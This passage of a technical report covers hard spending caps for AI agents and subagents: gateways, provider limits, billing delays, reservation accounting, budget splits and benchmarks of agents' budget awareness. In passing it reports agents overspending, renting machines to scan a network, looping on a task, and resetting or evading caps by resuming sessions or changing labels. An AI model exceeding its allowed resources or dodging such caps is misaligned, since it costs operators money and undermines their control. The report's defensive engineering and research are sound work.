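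The size of the bill also depends on how many of the tokens came from the cache. At Fable 5.2's input prices, 3.57 billion tokens would cost about $28,500 at the full rate and about $700 if nearly all of them were cached. Whether the bill counts as overspending depends on what the operator expected to pay and what the work was worth. But a budget that covered only the lead agent's tokens would have missed about two-thirds of the total.

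## How is a hard cap enforced on an agent and its subagents?

A hard cap needs software that adds up what an agent has used and blocks the next action when too little of the budget is left. Where this software runs determines which usage it can count. It can run in the agent's own loop, in a gateway that passes requests from agents to models, at the company that provides the model, or in the cloud account that is billed for machines and storage.

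| Where the cap sits | What it can count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's loop | Rounds, tool calls and model calls in one run | Other runs, and machines that the agent has started elsewhere |
| A gateway | Model calls from every agent that uses the gateway | Calls that go around it, and most tool costs |
| The model provider | A customer's whole use of that provider's models | Other providers' charges, and usually which task a call belongs to |
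| The cloud account | Machines, storage and other services in the account | Charges from other companies, and often the most recent spending |

### Caps in current products

The agent's loop is the easiest place to cap a single task. Ye and Tan compared eight widely used frameworks for building agents. All eight could limit rounds and running time, and seven fully supported token limits, but none had a budget in money. OpenAI's framework stops after 10 rounds by default, according to Tessl's copy of the reference for version 0.6.0.

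Anthropic's framework, which was not among the eight, does offer a dollar cap, and subagents' spending counts towards it. When the total reaches the cap, recent versions start no new subagents and stop any still running in the background.

Anthropic's *Track cost and usage* describes several gaps in this cap. The software estimates costs from a built-in price list, so its total can differ from the bill. The operator also pays for the response that crosses the cap. Resuming a saved session or clearing the conversation resets the budget, so a script that resumes the agent every time it hits a $5 cap has no limit on its total spending. Developers who write their own cap need a figure other than the "usage" field, which leaves out subagents.

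A gateway can enforce a cap even if the agent's code has a bug. Bertram (2026), in *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget*, sets one up on Microsoft's cloud for an agent that sorts customer support requests. Each request takes up to nine model calls. The gateway allows 20,000 tokens a minute and 4 million a day, and the daily limit is enough for about 208 requests. Once either limit is reached, the gateway refuses further calls before they reach the model.

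The gateway can estimate the length of a prompt before forwarding it. Without that estimate, it gets the size of each call only from the response, so the call that exceeds the limit still goes through. The gateway also keeps a separate count in each region, so an agent running in two regions gets 8 million tokens a day. In Bertram's example, the gateway identifies each agent by a label that the agent's own software supplies. An agent that changes its label gets a new budget, just as a new subdomain gets a new page allowance when a crawler counts pages per hostname. Bertram recommends counting by the application's sign-in identity instead.

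A model provider's cap is harder to evade because the provider refuses the request. Khan considers such caps stronger than anything on the operator's side, but they can't divide a budget among the agents in one session or cover several providers. The operator also has to turn on the right setting. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) explains that OpenAI's spend alerts never stop a request, while a separate hard limit makes requests fail once tracked spending reaches it. That limit returned to OpenAI's API only in July 2026, according to Torii. Anthropic lets customers cap spending for a whole organisation and for individual workspaces within it, so an operator could give an important agent its own capped workspace.

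The big cloud companies were also late to offer hard caps. Google Cloud acknowledges that many customers had built their own using destructive measures, such as detaching the payment method from an account. Its new caps pause a service and leave its data in place. They became generally available in November 2026, but InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reports that they cover only four services, two for AI models and two for running code. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that each cap applies to one service in one project. The caps don't cover ordinary rented machines, so a cap like this would not have stopped the agent that rented five such machines to scan DN42.

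In September 2026, AWS announced a broader cap that pauses a whole project for the rest of the month. Willison (2026) welcomed it in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, but noted that AWS had so far released it to a limited number of customers.

### What a late check costs

Many caps compare spending with the limit only after the money has gone. The overshoot is then roughly

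overshoot = spending rate × delay,

where the delay runs from the moment when spending passes the cap to the moment when it stops.

In the agent's own loop, the delay in enforcing a token cap is usually one model call, because the provider reports the total number of tokens only when the call ends. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a cap of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software halted it.

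Cloud billing data can lag hours behind actual spending. AWS updates its older budgeting tool, AWS Budgets, up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that spending can pass a threshold before it sends a notice. InfoQ puts the lag in the underlying billing data at up to 24 hours. The monthly spending cap on Google's Gemini API takes effect about ten minutes late, and customers pay for what they use in the meantime, according to *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*.

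The table shows the formula's results for four spending rates. PPC Land reports that one developer's Gemini charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes, which is the source of the $600 rate. The $50,000 rate comes from the agent that kept trying to correct an empty value in a company's accounts.

| Spending rate | 10 minutes late | 1 hour late | 10 hours late | 24 hours late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 an hour | $0.83 | $5 | $50 | $120 |
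| $270 an hour (DN42 agent) | $45 | $270 | $2,700 | $6,480 |
| $600 an hour (Gemini developer) | $100 | $600 | $6,000 | $14,400 |
| $50,000 an hour (accounts agent) | $8,333 | $50,000 | $500,000 | $1.2 million |

The formula doesn't include the size of the cap, so lowering the cap doesn't reduce the overshoot. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and ran up $14,000 in one day using Claude models. With billing data a day old, a $20 cap might not have limited the loss any more than a $2,000 cap.

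An operator can allow for the delay in billing data by stopping the agent early, at the cap minus the most it could spend during the delay. Suppose the cap is $500 and the data is 24 hours old. If the agent can spend at most $5 an hour, the operator should stop it when the bill shows $380. At $25 an hour, the agent could spend $600 before any of it appeared on the bill, so no threshold could guarantee that spending stays within the cap.

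The spending rate therefore needs its own limit. InfoQ reports that Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, advises blocking expensive types of machine in the accounts that agents use. The operator should also limit the number of machines, since an agent can run up a large bill with small ones. AWS logs a request to rent a machine within minutes, but the cost may not appear in the billing data until a day later, so a program that watches the log can intervene much sooner. Fresher billing data would also help, but it can cost extra. Snowflake, a database hosting company, warns in *Cost management* (2025) that hourly budget updates use more paid computing.

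### Reserving the money first

Reservation means setting aside the most an action could cost before it starts. For a model call, it works as follows:

1. The software estimates the number of input tokens and looks up the most output that the request allows.
2. It multiplies both numbers by the provider's prices to get the maximum cost.
3. If the budget can't cover that amount, the software refuses the call. Otherwise it subtracts the full amount immediately.
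4. When the call ends, the software works out the actual cost and returns the difference to the budget.

Suppose a request contains 50,000 input tokens at $8 per million and allows 8,000 output tokens at $40 per million. The software reserves $0.40 + $0.32 = $0.72. If the model writes only 1,000 tokens, the call costs $0.44 and the software returns $0.28 to the budget.

As long as no call costs more than its reservation, the money spent plus the money reserved can't exceed the cap, however many calls are running at once.

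Khan compared reservation with five common safeguards on an agent that kept retrying a failed step under a two-cent cap. Three safeguards limited rounds and two checked the cost after each call. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while his own reservation software never did. The 30 runs were nearly identical because he had set the model's randomness to zero, so they provide little more evidence than a single run. But the software also stayed within its cap in 160 further runs at several levels of randomness. In a related test with a smaller cap, limits on rounds let spending reach roughly 14 times the cap.

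Some actions have no maximum cost. A rented machine, for example, costs money by the hour until someone switches it off. The software can reserve money for a fixed period, such as four hours, but it has to shut the machine down when that period ends unless the agent reserves more.

### Estimates that are too high or too low

A safe estimate ties up money that the agent may never spend. Khan's default method, which estimates the cost from the size of the text and adds a wide safety margin, reserves four to six times the actual cost. A version that adapts to earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1 times. Counting the tokens directly brought the estimate close to the actual cost but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

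Overestimating the cost of calls has little effect on a single agent. If each call costs $0.10 and the software reserves $0.50 for it, an agent with a $10 cap stops with $0.40 unspent. The effect is much larger when many subagents work at once. The same $10 could pay for 100 simultaneous calls, but the software would allow only 20.

An estimate can also be too low if it leaves out hidden reasoning, which Khan reports can be 5 to 50 times the visible output. A call can then exceed its reservation, and the guarantee fails. Khan recommends first limiting reasoning through the provider's settings and using reservation as a backup.

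The guarantee also fails if the provider reports too little usage, because the software then returns too much money to the budget. Khan simulated a provider that reported only a fifth of the real cost. Every session exceeded the cap, by an average of 138%. Comparing the software's records with the true charges after every three calls cut the average overshoot to 23%. This requires up-to-date charges, so it wouldn't work with a bill that arrives a day late.

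### Three subagents and one remaining dollar

Reservation can also prevent a race between subagents that share a balance. Suppose a run with a $10 cap has spent $9. Without reservation, three subagents could each read the balance, find $1 left, and make a call that costs $0.80, which would bring the total to $11.40.

With reservation, one subagent takes $0.80 out of the budget before its call begins. That leaves $0.20, so the software refuses the other two subagents' calls and the total stays at $9.80. If the first call costs less than estimated, the unused money goes back into the budget and may be enough for another subagent to try again.

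The software must check the balance and subtract the reservation in one uninterruptible step. Otherwise, all three subagents could still read the balance before any of them reduces it. Programmers usually prevent this with a lock, which makes each subagent wait until the one before it has updated the balance.

Khan reproduced the problem with three subagents running on a small Claude model. Amounts in the table are in thousandths of a cent. Each call cost 23, and the software estimated 31.

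| Version | Cap | Calls made | Total spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split equally | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split equally | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The careless version overshot because three calls added up to slightly more than the cap. With a cap of 100, the same code would have stayed within budget every time, so a programmer could easily test it and miss the mistake. As in Khan's other test, the 30 runs were nearly identical, so they show how the race happens but not how often it happens in practice.

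The careful versions stayed within the lower cap but allowed fewer than the two calls it had room for. The version with a lock allowed only one, because two reservations of 31 total 62, which is over the cap. Splitting the budget gave each subagent 20, less than the estimate for a single call, so none of them did any work.

For the split versions, Khan used a budget that a program can't copy. He wrote it in Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. Splitting a budget uses up the original, so a lead agent can't give the same dollar to two subagents or spend a dollar it has already given away. The compiler rejects code that would do either, before any agent runs.

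Khan's copy-proof budget in Rust mainly protects against programmers who forget to add a lock when several subagents share a budget, since a correct lock also works. For a single agent, a four-line counter in Python, a more common language, also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs. None of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue of overruns uses Rust. His budget also exists only inside one running program, so agents spread across several computers would need a shared service to keep the balance.

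### Dividing a budget among subagents

Giving each subagent a separate budget avoids the race, but someone has to choose the shares. In Agent Contracts, Ye and Tan's system, the budgets handed to subagents may not add up to more than the parent's budget:

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*.

The rule applies separately to each resource, such as tokens or web searches. It also applies when a subagent gives part of its budget to its own subagents, so adding layers of delegation can't increase the total budget.

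Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10% to 15% of the budget for coordination and surprises. A lead agent with $10 might keep $1 and give three subagents $3 each. It could also divide the $9 according to how hard each part of the task looks, or let subagents ask for what they need, up to a maximum. If one subagent finishes after spending $1.80 of its $3, the remaining $1.20 goes into a shared pool that the others can draw on.

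A test of the rule covered 50 research topics, with one agent gathering material, one analysing it and one writing the report. The budgets handed out never exceeded the total of 100,000 tokens. But the rule limits only what the lead agent hands out, so an agent can still overspend, and one used 56,000 tokens on a budget of 40,000. A 15% reserve could not have covered the extra 16,000. To keep each agent within its budget, the software would also have to reserve the tokens for each call.

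*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that manages agents much as an operating system manages programs. It counts what each agent uses against that agent's allowance, its parent's, and so on up to the top. Suppose a lead agent may make 100 model calls, its subagent 60, and the subagent's helper 20. Each call by the helper uses one call from each of the three allowances, and the software refuses further calls by the helper once any of the three runs out.

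With this accounting, the subagents' limits could safely add up to more than the parent's. Three subagents could each have a limit of 60 calls, and the parent's limit would still stop them at 100 in total. A subagent with a hard problem could use more than a third of the calls without asking for a transfer. But the busiest subagents could use up calls that the others need. When Khan let four subagents draw on one shared pool, they got 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. Fixed shares are better when every subagent's work is essential, and a shared pool is better when they are all searching for the same answer in different places.

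Agent libOS also reserves the maximum an action could use before it runs, then adjusts the count to actual use afterwards. If a crash leaves it unclear whether the action took place and no better measurement is available, it counts the maximum as used. Zhang warns that Agent libOS's counters don't measure money. For example, they may count a model call once even if the system sends the request several times, so an operator who wants to limit spending still needs a cap in dollars.

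### What should happen at the cap

When an agent runs out of budget, the software should start no new work, stop the subagents and switch off anything billed by the hour. A cap in the agent's loop doesn't do all of this automatically. It can end the conversation with the model while the machines the agent rented keep running.

The harness also has to detect that the budget is gone, or it may treat the refusal as a temporary fault and keep trying. OpenAI's framework raises a specific error when an agent exceeds its limit on rounds, and Anthropic's labels the result with the cap that the agent hit. Refusals from elsewhere can be harder to interpret. Bertram's gateway returns code 429 when an agent exceeds its limit on tokens per minute and 403 when it has used up its daily quota, and waiting a minute resolves only the 429. When a customer reaches a spending limit they set with Anthropic, requests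 fail with code 400, which is also the usual code for a badly formed request. The harness therefore has to read the error message as well, which says when access will resume.

Stopping cleanly costs money, so the cap on ordinary work should be slightly below the real one. In the earlier example, the agent's conversation starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per round, so it reaches 220,000 tokens after 100 rounds. Reading it once more on Fable 5.2 to write a summary costs about $0.04 with caching or $1.76 without. With an ordinary API key, Anthropic's agent software keeps cached text for only five minutes by default. If the agent waits an hour for a person's answer, the next call will probably cost at least $1.76, so a reserve of $0.10 would no longer be enough.

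The reserve also needs its own permissions. If the agent can use the reserve for anything, it will probably use it for more of the same work. Once the agent reaches the reserve, the software could allow only a few actions, such as writing a summary, undoing a half-finished change and shutting down machines.

Work that can't safely stop halfway, such as moving a company's database to a new server, needs a larger reservation. Before the agent begins, the software should set aside enough budget for the whole move and for undoing it if it fails.

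A saved state lets someone continue the work later without paying to redo all of it. OpenAI's framework, for example, can resume an interrupted run from a saved state. But a record of the conversation may not show whether the last action took effect. If an agent sends a payment and stops before the bank replies, it could send the payment again when it resumes.

Agent libOS handles this by recording each external action before carrying it out. When it restarts after a crash, it releases the reservation for any action it can show never began. If an action may have begun, it marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't repeat the action automatically. It can also flag the run as "needs_attention" so a person can check with the bank before the agent continues.

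Anyone deciding whether to raise a cap needs to know what the agent has spent, what it has finished and what the rest might cost. It helps to ask them for a decision before the money runs out. AWS's new spend limits send warnings at 50%, 75% and 90% (Heaton, 2026, *A billing alert is not a spending limit*). The software company Jamf restricts which models its engineers can use as they approach their daily budgets, but doesn't interrupt sessions in progress (HKU SPACE, *Tokenomics at scale*).

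If nobody answers, the agent should stay stopped. Willison acknowledges that businesses don't want a budget to make their applications fail, but expects most to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. Staying stopped is a sensible default for work that can wait until morning. For an agent that keeps a shop's checkout running, an overnight pause could cost more than the overspending, so its operator needs either a larger reserve or someone on call who can approve more money.

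## Do AI agents keep to a budget they are told about?

An enforced cap works even if the agent doesn't know about it. But an agent that knows its budget could plan its work to fit, warn its operator if the budget is too small, and write up its results before the budget runs out.

Working within a budget takes three abilities, and a model can be good at one and bad at the others. Suppose an operator tells an agent to check 200 links on a shop's website with at most 50 actions. Staying within the budget only requires stopping at 50. Predicting how many actions the task needs means noticing early that 50 won't cover 200 links if each action opens one page. Using the budget well means checking the payment page before a ten-year-old press release, or writing a script that checks every link at once.

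### Staying within the budget

Early results were poor. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024), which introduced the TALE method, gives an example in which a model wrote 157 tokens when given a budget of 10, nearly twice as many as it wrote with a budget of 50. Ye and Tan cite this as evidence that prompting alone can't enforce a strict budget.

Researchers have since trained models to keep to a budget more closely. The method in *BudgetThinker* (2025) inserts markers into the model's text as it writes that show how many tokens remain. *SelfBudgeter* (2025) describes a model that predicts how many tokens it will need and then uses that estimate as its budget. Both methods deal with the length of a single answer.

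Keeping to a budget is harder for an agent because it has to spread the budget over many rounds. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) told two small Qwen models their total and remaining budget at every round. Before extra training, the larger model, with 9 billion parameters, finished within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs.

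*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents can turn their abilities into reusable tools that take little compute to run, and found that some current agents failed to manage a stated token budget. When a cutoff enforced the budget, 48 of 60 runs did worse than the underlying model without a tool-building step. Some agents improved a lot when the researchers removed the cutoff but still stated the budget. Most still did worse than the underlying model, so overspending was only part of the problem.

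Keeping to a tight budget can also make the answers worse. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that the accuracy of six models on mathematics problems fell substantially as the cap tightened from 32,000 tokens to 1,000. The drop tended to be smaller for models that wrote concisely to begin with. Without a tight cap, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 4,844 tokens per problem and Qwen 3.6 Plus averaged 18,099. A cap of 8,000 would fit a typical Gemini answer but cut off a typical Qwen answer before the halfway point, so an operator who switches models may need to change the budget too.

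### Predicting the cost

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could forecast their own resource use in the middle of a task. The models, which newer ones have since replaced, were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The four test environments were a box-pushing puzzle, questions that take several searches, real software bugs, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage space.

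The researchers scored the forecasts by replaying finished runs:

1. The agent does the task with no budget, and the software logs the cost of every turn.
2. The researchers show the same model the log up to a given turn and ask how much more it will need. The model gives a range or declares the task impossible within the budget.
3. They repeat the question for every turn except the last, and compare each answer with what actually happened.

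Asking during the original run would have used tokens and mixed the cost of forecasting with the cost of the task.

For a run that succeeded, a forecast range scores 1 − (width of the range ÷ actual remaining use) if it contains the actual remaining use, and 0 if it doesn't. If the run used another 1,000 tokens, a forecast of 900 to 1,100 scores 0.8, one of 600 to 1,400 scores 0.2, and one of 500 to 900 scores 0.

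Task success correlated only weakly with budget awareness, at about 0.35, which would account for roughly 12% of the variation. The paper is inconsistent about whether this correlation refers to the cost ranges or to predictions of success, but individual results also show that a model can solve more tasks while estimating costs less accurately. On the search questions, Opus solved the most (75.8%), but its ranges contained the true cost only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet, which solved 71.1%.

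All five models tended to be optimistic in all four environments, similar to what Bai and colleagues had found with coding agents. The weaker models were more optimistic. On runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Even so, the warnings were useful. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if software had stopped each run the first time the model output "impossible".

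| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped early | False alarms, as a share of forecasts on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

These savings look surprisingly large for models that recognise failure late. One likely reason is that the model is asked every turn, and a single answer of "impossible" stops the run. If each answer had an independent 15% chance of being "impossible", 62% of runs would stop within six turns. Asking repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely, and early stopping lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

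The savings apply only to failed runs and don't include the tokens used to ask the question. If failed runs account for 30% of an operator's tokens, saving half of those tokens cuts the total by 15%. Early stopping saved almost no tokens on the search questions because the runs were so short.

Simple arithmetic sometimes forecasts resource use as well as the model does. In the warehouse runs, the researchers multiplied the average use per turn so far by the number of turns left. The models usually forecast storage space better than this formula, but the formula was often as good at forecasting money. The formula had an advantage because every run lasted exactly 12 turns, and an operator can't assume a fixed length for most tasks.

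Training improved yes-or-no judgements more than predicted ranges of resource use. A small Qwen model's accuracy at judging whether a box puzzle was still solvable within budget rose from 25.5% to about 90% after it learned from examples. Further training by trial and error raised the share of its ranges that contained the actual resource use from 10.5% to 47%. Models trained on the puzzles and tested on the search questions, or the reverse, kept only 17% to 36% of their scores.

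### Dividing one budget among several problems

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems at a time and one budget for all of them. Each set contained three easy problems, two medium ones and one hard one, in random order and without labels. There were 50 sets each in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Each model's budget was either 20% or 80% of what it used on such sets without a limit, because some models normally use far more than others.

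In half of the tests, the models had no tools and the budget was measured in output tokens. In the other half, they worked as agents and the budget was measured in actions. Each command that did some computing, such as running Python, compiling a program or searching a file for a word, used one action. It did so however much computing it involved, and even if it failed. Listing files and writing down answers did not count. Agents could see how many actions they had left. After the last one, software blocked further computing but still let them hand in answers.

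To estimate what each model could have achieved, the researchers also ran it on every problem separately, five times at each of five budget sizes. They used the success rates to find the split of the shared budget that should produce the most correct answers. Each of the six problems had six options, including no budget, which gives 6⁶ = 46,656 possible splits, few enough for a computer to check them all.

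The table shows the agents' results out of six, averaged over the three subjects.

| Model | Own split, 20% budget | Best split, 20% budget | Own split, 80% budget | Best split, 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
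| Hy-3 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 4.0 |

Including the tests without tools, the best split of the budget beat the model's own split in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. Here too, general ability was a poor predictor of how well a model divided a budget. Pairs of models with similar scores on an index of more than 50 benchmarks differed about as much in this skill as pairs with less similar scores.

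The best split is an unfairly high standard, because it was calculated using results that showed which problems the model could solve and how much of the budget each would take. With only five runs at each budget size, the calculation also tends to favour sizes at which the model did well by chance. The gap therefore overstates what better planning could recover.

The models' mistakes are stronger evidence that they planned badly. Without tools, every model did worse on the last problem than on the first, at both budget sizes. Under the tight budget, the models used between 20.5% and 52.9% of their output on the first problem, while an equal share would be 16.7%. The order was random, so there was no good reason to favour the first problem.

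With the tight budget, GLM, Hy-3, GPT and Opus most often missed a solvable problem because they had used up the budget on other problems. With the looser budget, DeepSeek, GLM, Hy-3 and GPT most often gave up partway through a problem they had solved when given it alone.

Wang and colleagues also tried a rule that made agents work on every problem once before returning to any, much as IRLbot gives every domain a small starting budget. In programming, the rule helped all three models they tried, and DeepSeek's score rose from 2.6 to 4.1 out of six. Results were mixed in the other subjects, and Hy-3's abstract reasoning score fell from 1.2 to 0.5. According to the researchers, a quick test of a program gives a good idea of whether more work will help, but a quick look at a mathematics problem often doesn't.

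### Showing the agent what is left

A larger budget does little for an agent that doesn't use it. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Raising its limit from 10 searches and 10 page visits to 100 of each increased accuracy only from 10.3% to 12.6%, and even higher limits didn't help further. With a limit of 100, the agent made about 14 searches per question, usually stopping because it thought it had found the answer or was stuck.

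The researchers then added a short message after every tool result, stating how much of each allowance the agent had used and how much was left. They also advised the agent at the start on how to behave at different budget levels. With these additions and a limit of 10, accuracy was 12.8%, about the same as with a limit of 100 and no message, and the cost was 31% lower. Accuracy kept improving as the limit rose.

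Under the same limit of 10, though, the agent spent more when told its budget, at 6.8 cents per question compared with 5.2 cents without the message. It used more of its allowance and found more answers, but the improvements were modest, between 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points across three models and three sets of questions.

Liu and colleagues built a fuller system, BATS, around the same message. When the agent proposes an answer, BATS has it check the answer against each requirement in the question. The agent then continues with the same lead or switches to another, depending on the result and the remaining budget. BATS was more accurate than competing methods, used fewer tool calls and cost less.

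### Letting the budget steer the search

*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes BAVT, a method in which the software that chooses the agent's next lead takes the remaining budget into account. BAVT keeps several leads open, and after each step the model scores how much progress the step made. It scores progress rather than the overall quality of the work because models tend to overrate their own work.

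If lead *i* has a value *V*ᵢ, the software chooses it with a probability proportional to

*V*ᵢ^(1/*r*),

where *r* is the fraction of the budget left, in tool calls or tokens, whichever is lower. Take two leads with values of 0.8 and 0.4. With the full budget left, the better lead has a 67% chance of coming next. The chance is 80% with half the budget left, 94% with a quarter and 99.9% with a tenth. The agent explores widely at first and commits to its best lead as the budget runs down. If it runs out of tool calls without any answer, the software makes it answer from the most promising lead.

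On four sets of questions that require several facts, a 20-billion-parameter model using BAVT got 33.8% exactly right with five tool calls. The same model got 33.4% with 20 calls when it made repeated independent attempts and took the most common answer. Li and colleagues also added the parts of BAVT one at a time, with a limit of ten calls. Under that limit, repeated attempts scored 26.8% and choosing among leads at random scored 21.5%. Adding progress scores to the random choice raised its score to 30.9%, and also weighing the remaining budget raised it to 38.8%.

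Li and colleagues also proved that BAVT will very probably reach an answer if the budget is large enough. They didn't prove that the answer will be correct. They also assumed that at least one lead makes progress at every step, which isn't true when, for example, an agent is trying to repair a file that no longer exists.

### Training agents to respect a budget

An agent trained by trial and error attempts many tasks, and a formula sets the reward for each attempt. Lamb and colleagues compared eleven formulas, using budgets for tokens, tool calls or rounds. Let *R* be 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 if it didn't, and let *C* be the amount it used divided by its budget. The table shows three of the formulas. Its last column compares each formula's percentage of tasks solved within budget with that of the best formula at each budget, and gives the average gap in percentage points.

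| Reward | Solved within budget | Solved at 20% over | Failed within budget | Failed at 20% over | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R* within budget, 0 over it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| *R* within budget, −1 over it | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 6.0 |
| *R* minus half the overspend (*C* − 1), up to 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.1 | 14.0 |

The mild penalty worked worst. Under it, an agent that solves a task at 20% over budget still gets 0.9 of the full reward, so it has little reason to stop in time. Agents trained with the harsh penalty generally overspent least often, but they solved fewer tasks within budget, perhaps because they became hesitant near the limit. Ending each training run at the budget left a gap of 7.6, probably because the agent never learned from what it did beyond that point. The smallest gap, 2.9, came from a formula that raised the penalty when the agent overspent often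 and also penalized the size of the overspend.

The trained agents adjusted to budgets they had not met before and to a different set of tasks. They fitted more calls to other programs into each round when they had fewer rounds, as their instructions had recommended, averaging about 1.9 calls with a budget of 10 rounds and 1.5 to 1.6 with 32.

Commercial developers now use similar penalties. Lamb and colleagues trace the harsh penalty to Kimi K3, and another that penalizes resource use from the first action to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. So the main change since TALE is that developers no longer rely only on asking a model to be brief. But no formula produced an agent that always kept to its budget, and Lamb and colleagues write that a strict budget "still requires a cutoff". Each of their agents also managed only one kind of budget at a time, and most of their comparisons are based on a single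 training run.

### What developers' written rules ask for

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, lists "controlling side effects" and "staying within bounds" among the ways to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents may have to fill in details their instructions leave out, while being careful about their effects on the world. Under the Spec, models should also not accumulate computing power, credentials or other resources as a goal of their own. That rule wouldn't clearly cover the DN42 agent, which rented its five machines for the task its operator had set.

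Anthropic relies more on general judgement. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) traces most foreseeable failures to a model's bad values, lack of wisdom, or limited knowledge of itself, the world or the situation. The forecasts that Lin and colleagues collected are a good example of limited self-knowledge, since a model with excellent values can still exceed its budget if it doesn't know how much its work will use.

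These passages state general aims without setting specific limits, so they are hard to test. OpenAI has released prompts for checking whether models follow the Spec, but a model's reply to a prompt can't show what an agent would spend or change over a long task. BAGEN and R³-Bench measure spending, but neither checks for side effects.

### Using self-management together with a cap

An agent that manages its budget well gets more done before the cap stops it. It can also warn its operator that a task looks hopeless, and the right response depends on what the task is worth. If finishing would cost another $2 and the result is worth $50, continuing makes sense even with a 5% chance of success. If the result is worth $10, the chance has to be above 20%. The models in BAGEN were too optimistic, so an operator has reason to look into a run when one of them reports that the task is impossible, but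 can't assume a run is going well just because the model hasn't given a warning.

Self-management can't replace the cap, because even an agent that usually complies will sometimes overspend. If it keeps to its budget in 99% of 10,000 runs, it overspends in 100 of them, and without a cap nothing limits the amount. Those runs are also likely to be the ones where its judgement is worst. An agent in a retry loop may well believe that the next attempt will succeed, and an agent that never sees the price of a rented machine can't include it in its plans.

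An operator could tell the agent that it has $9 and enforce a cap of $10. An agent that goes slightly over $9 can then still finish its work, while one stuck in a loop stops at $10.

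## When is an adaptive budget better than a fixed cap?

A fixed cap of $10 stops an agent that is stuck in a loop, but it also stops one that needs another $2 to finish its task. With an adaptive budget, the operator can raise the limit for just the agent that is making progress.

The main advantage of a fixed cap is that little can go wrong with it. The operator picks one number and knows before the run starts how much the agent can use. An auditor only has to check that the software enforced the number, and nothing the agent writes can change it.

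A single fixed cap rarely suits both short and long tasks, and one high enough for the longest seldom takes effect. *CodeClash* (2025), a test of coding agents, limited each round of editing to 30 turns and $1. The agents almost never reached the $1 limit, though some models often ran out of turns.

An adaptive budget suits tasks that vary in length, and the operator doesn't have to know in advance which ones are long. But the rule that adjusts the budget depends on a signal, such as evidence of progress. That signal can be wrong, and the agent or someone else may be able to fake it.

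### A thousand tasks under three budgets

Suppose an operator has 1,000 tasks. Of these, 900 need 20 actions each, 80 need 200 each, and the other 20 never finish however long the agent works. The operator can't tell them apart at the start.

With a fixed cap of 50 actions, the agent completes the 900 short tasks and stops before finishing the other 100, using 900 × 20 + 100 × 50 = 23,000 actions. A cap of 250 lets it also complete the 80 long tasks but raises the total to 900 × 20 + 80 × 200 + 20 × 250 = 39,000.

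The adaptive budget starts at 50 actions. If a task is unfinished by then, the software runs a progress check, and a task that passes may use up to 250. Suppose 90% of the long tasks and 20% of the endless ones pass. Then 72 long tasks continue and finish, while 8 stop at 50. Of the endless tasks, 4 run to 250 and 16 stop at 50.

| Budget | Tasks completed | Total actions | Actions spent on endless tasks | Most one task can use |
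|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of 50 | 900 | 23,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Fixed cap of 250 | 980 | 39,000 | 5,000 | 250 |
| 50, extended to 250 after a check | 972 | 34,600 | 1,800 | 250 |

The check cuts the number of actions used on endless tasks by almost two-thirds compared with the fixed cap of 250, and the worst case for a single task stays the same. Total actions fall by only 11%, because most actions go to tasks that finish.

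The check saves 4,400 actions but loses eight tasks, a saving of 550 actions per lost task. The fixed cap of 250 is therefore better for an operator who values a finished task at more than 550 actions, even though it wastes more actions.

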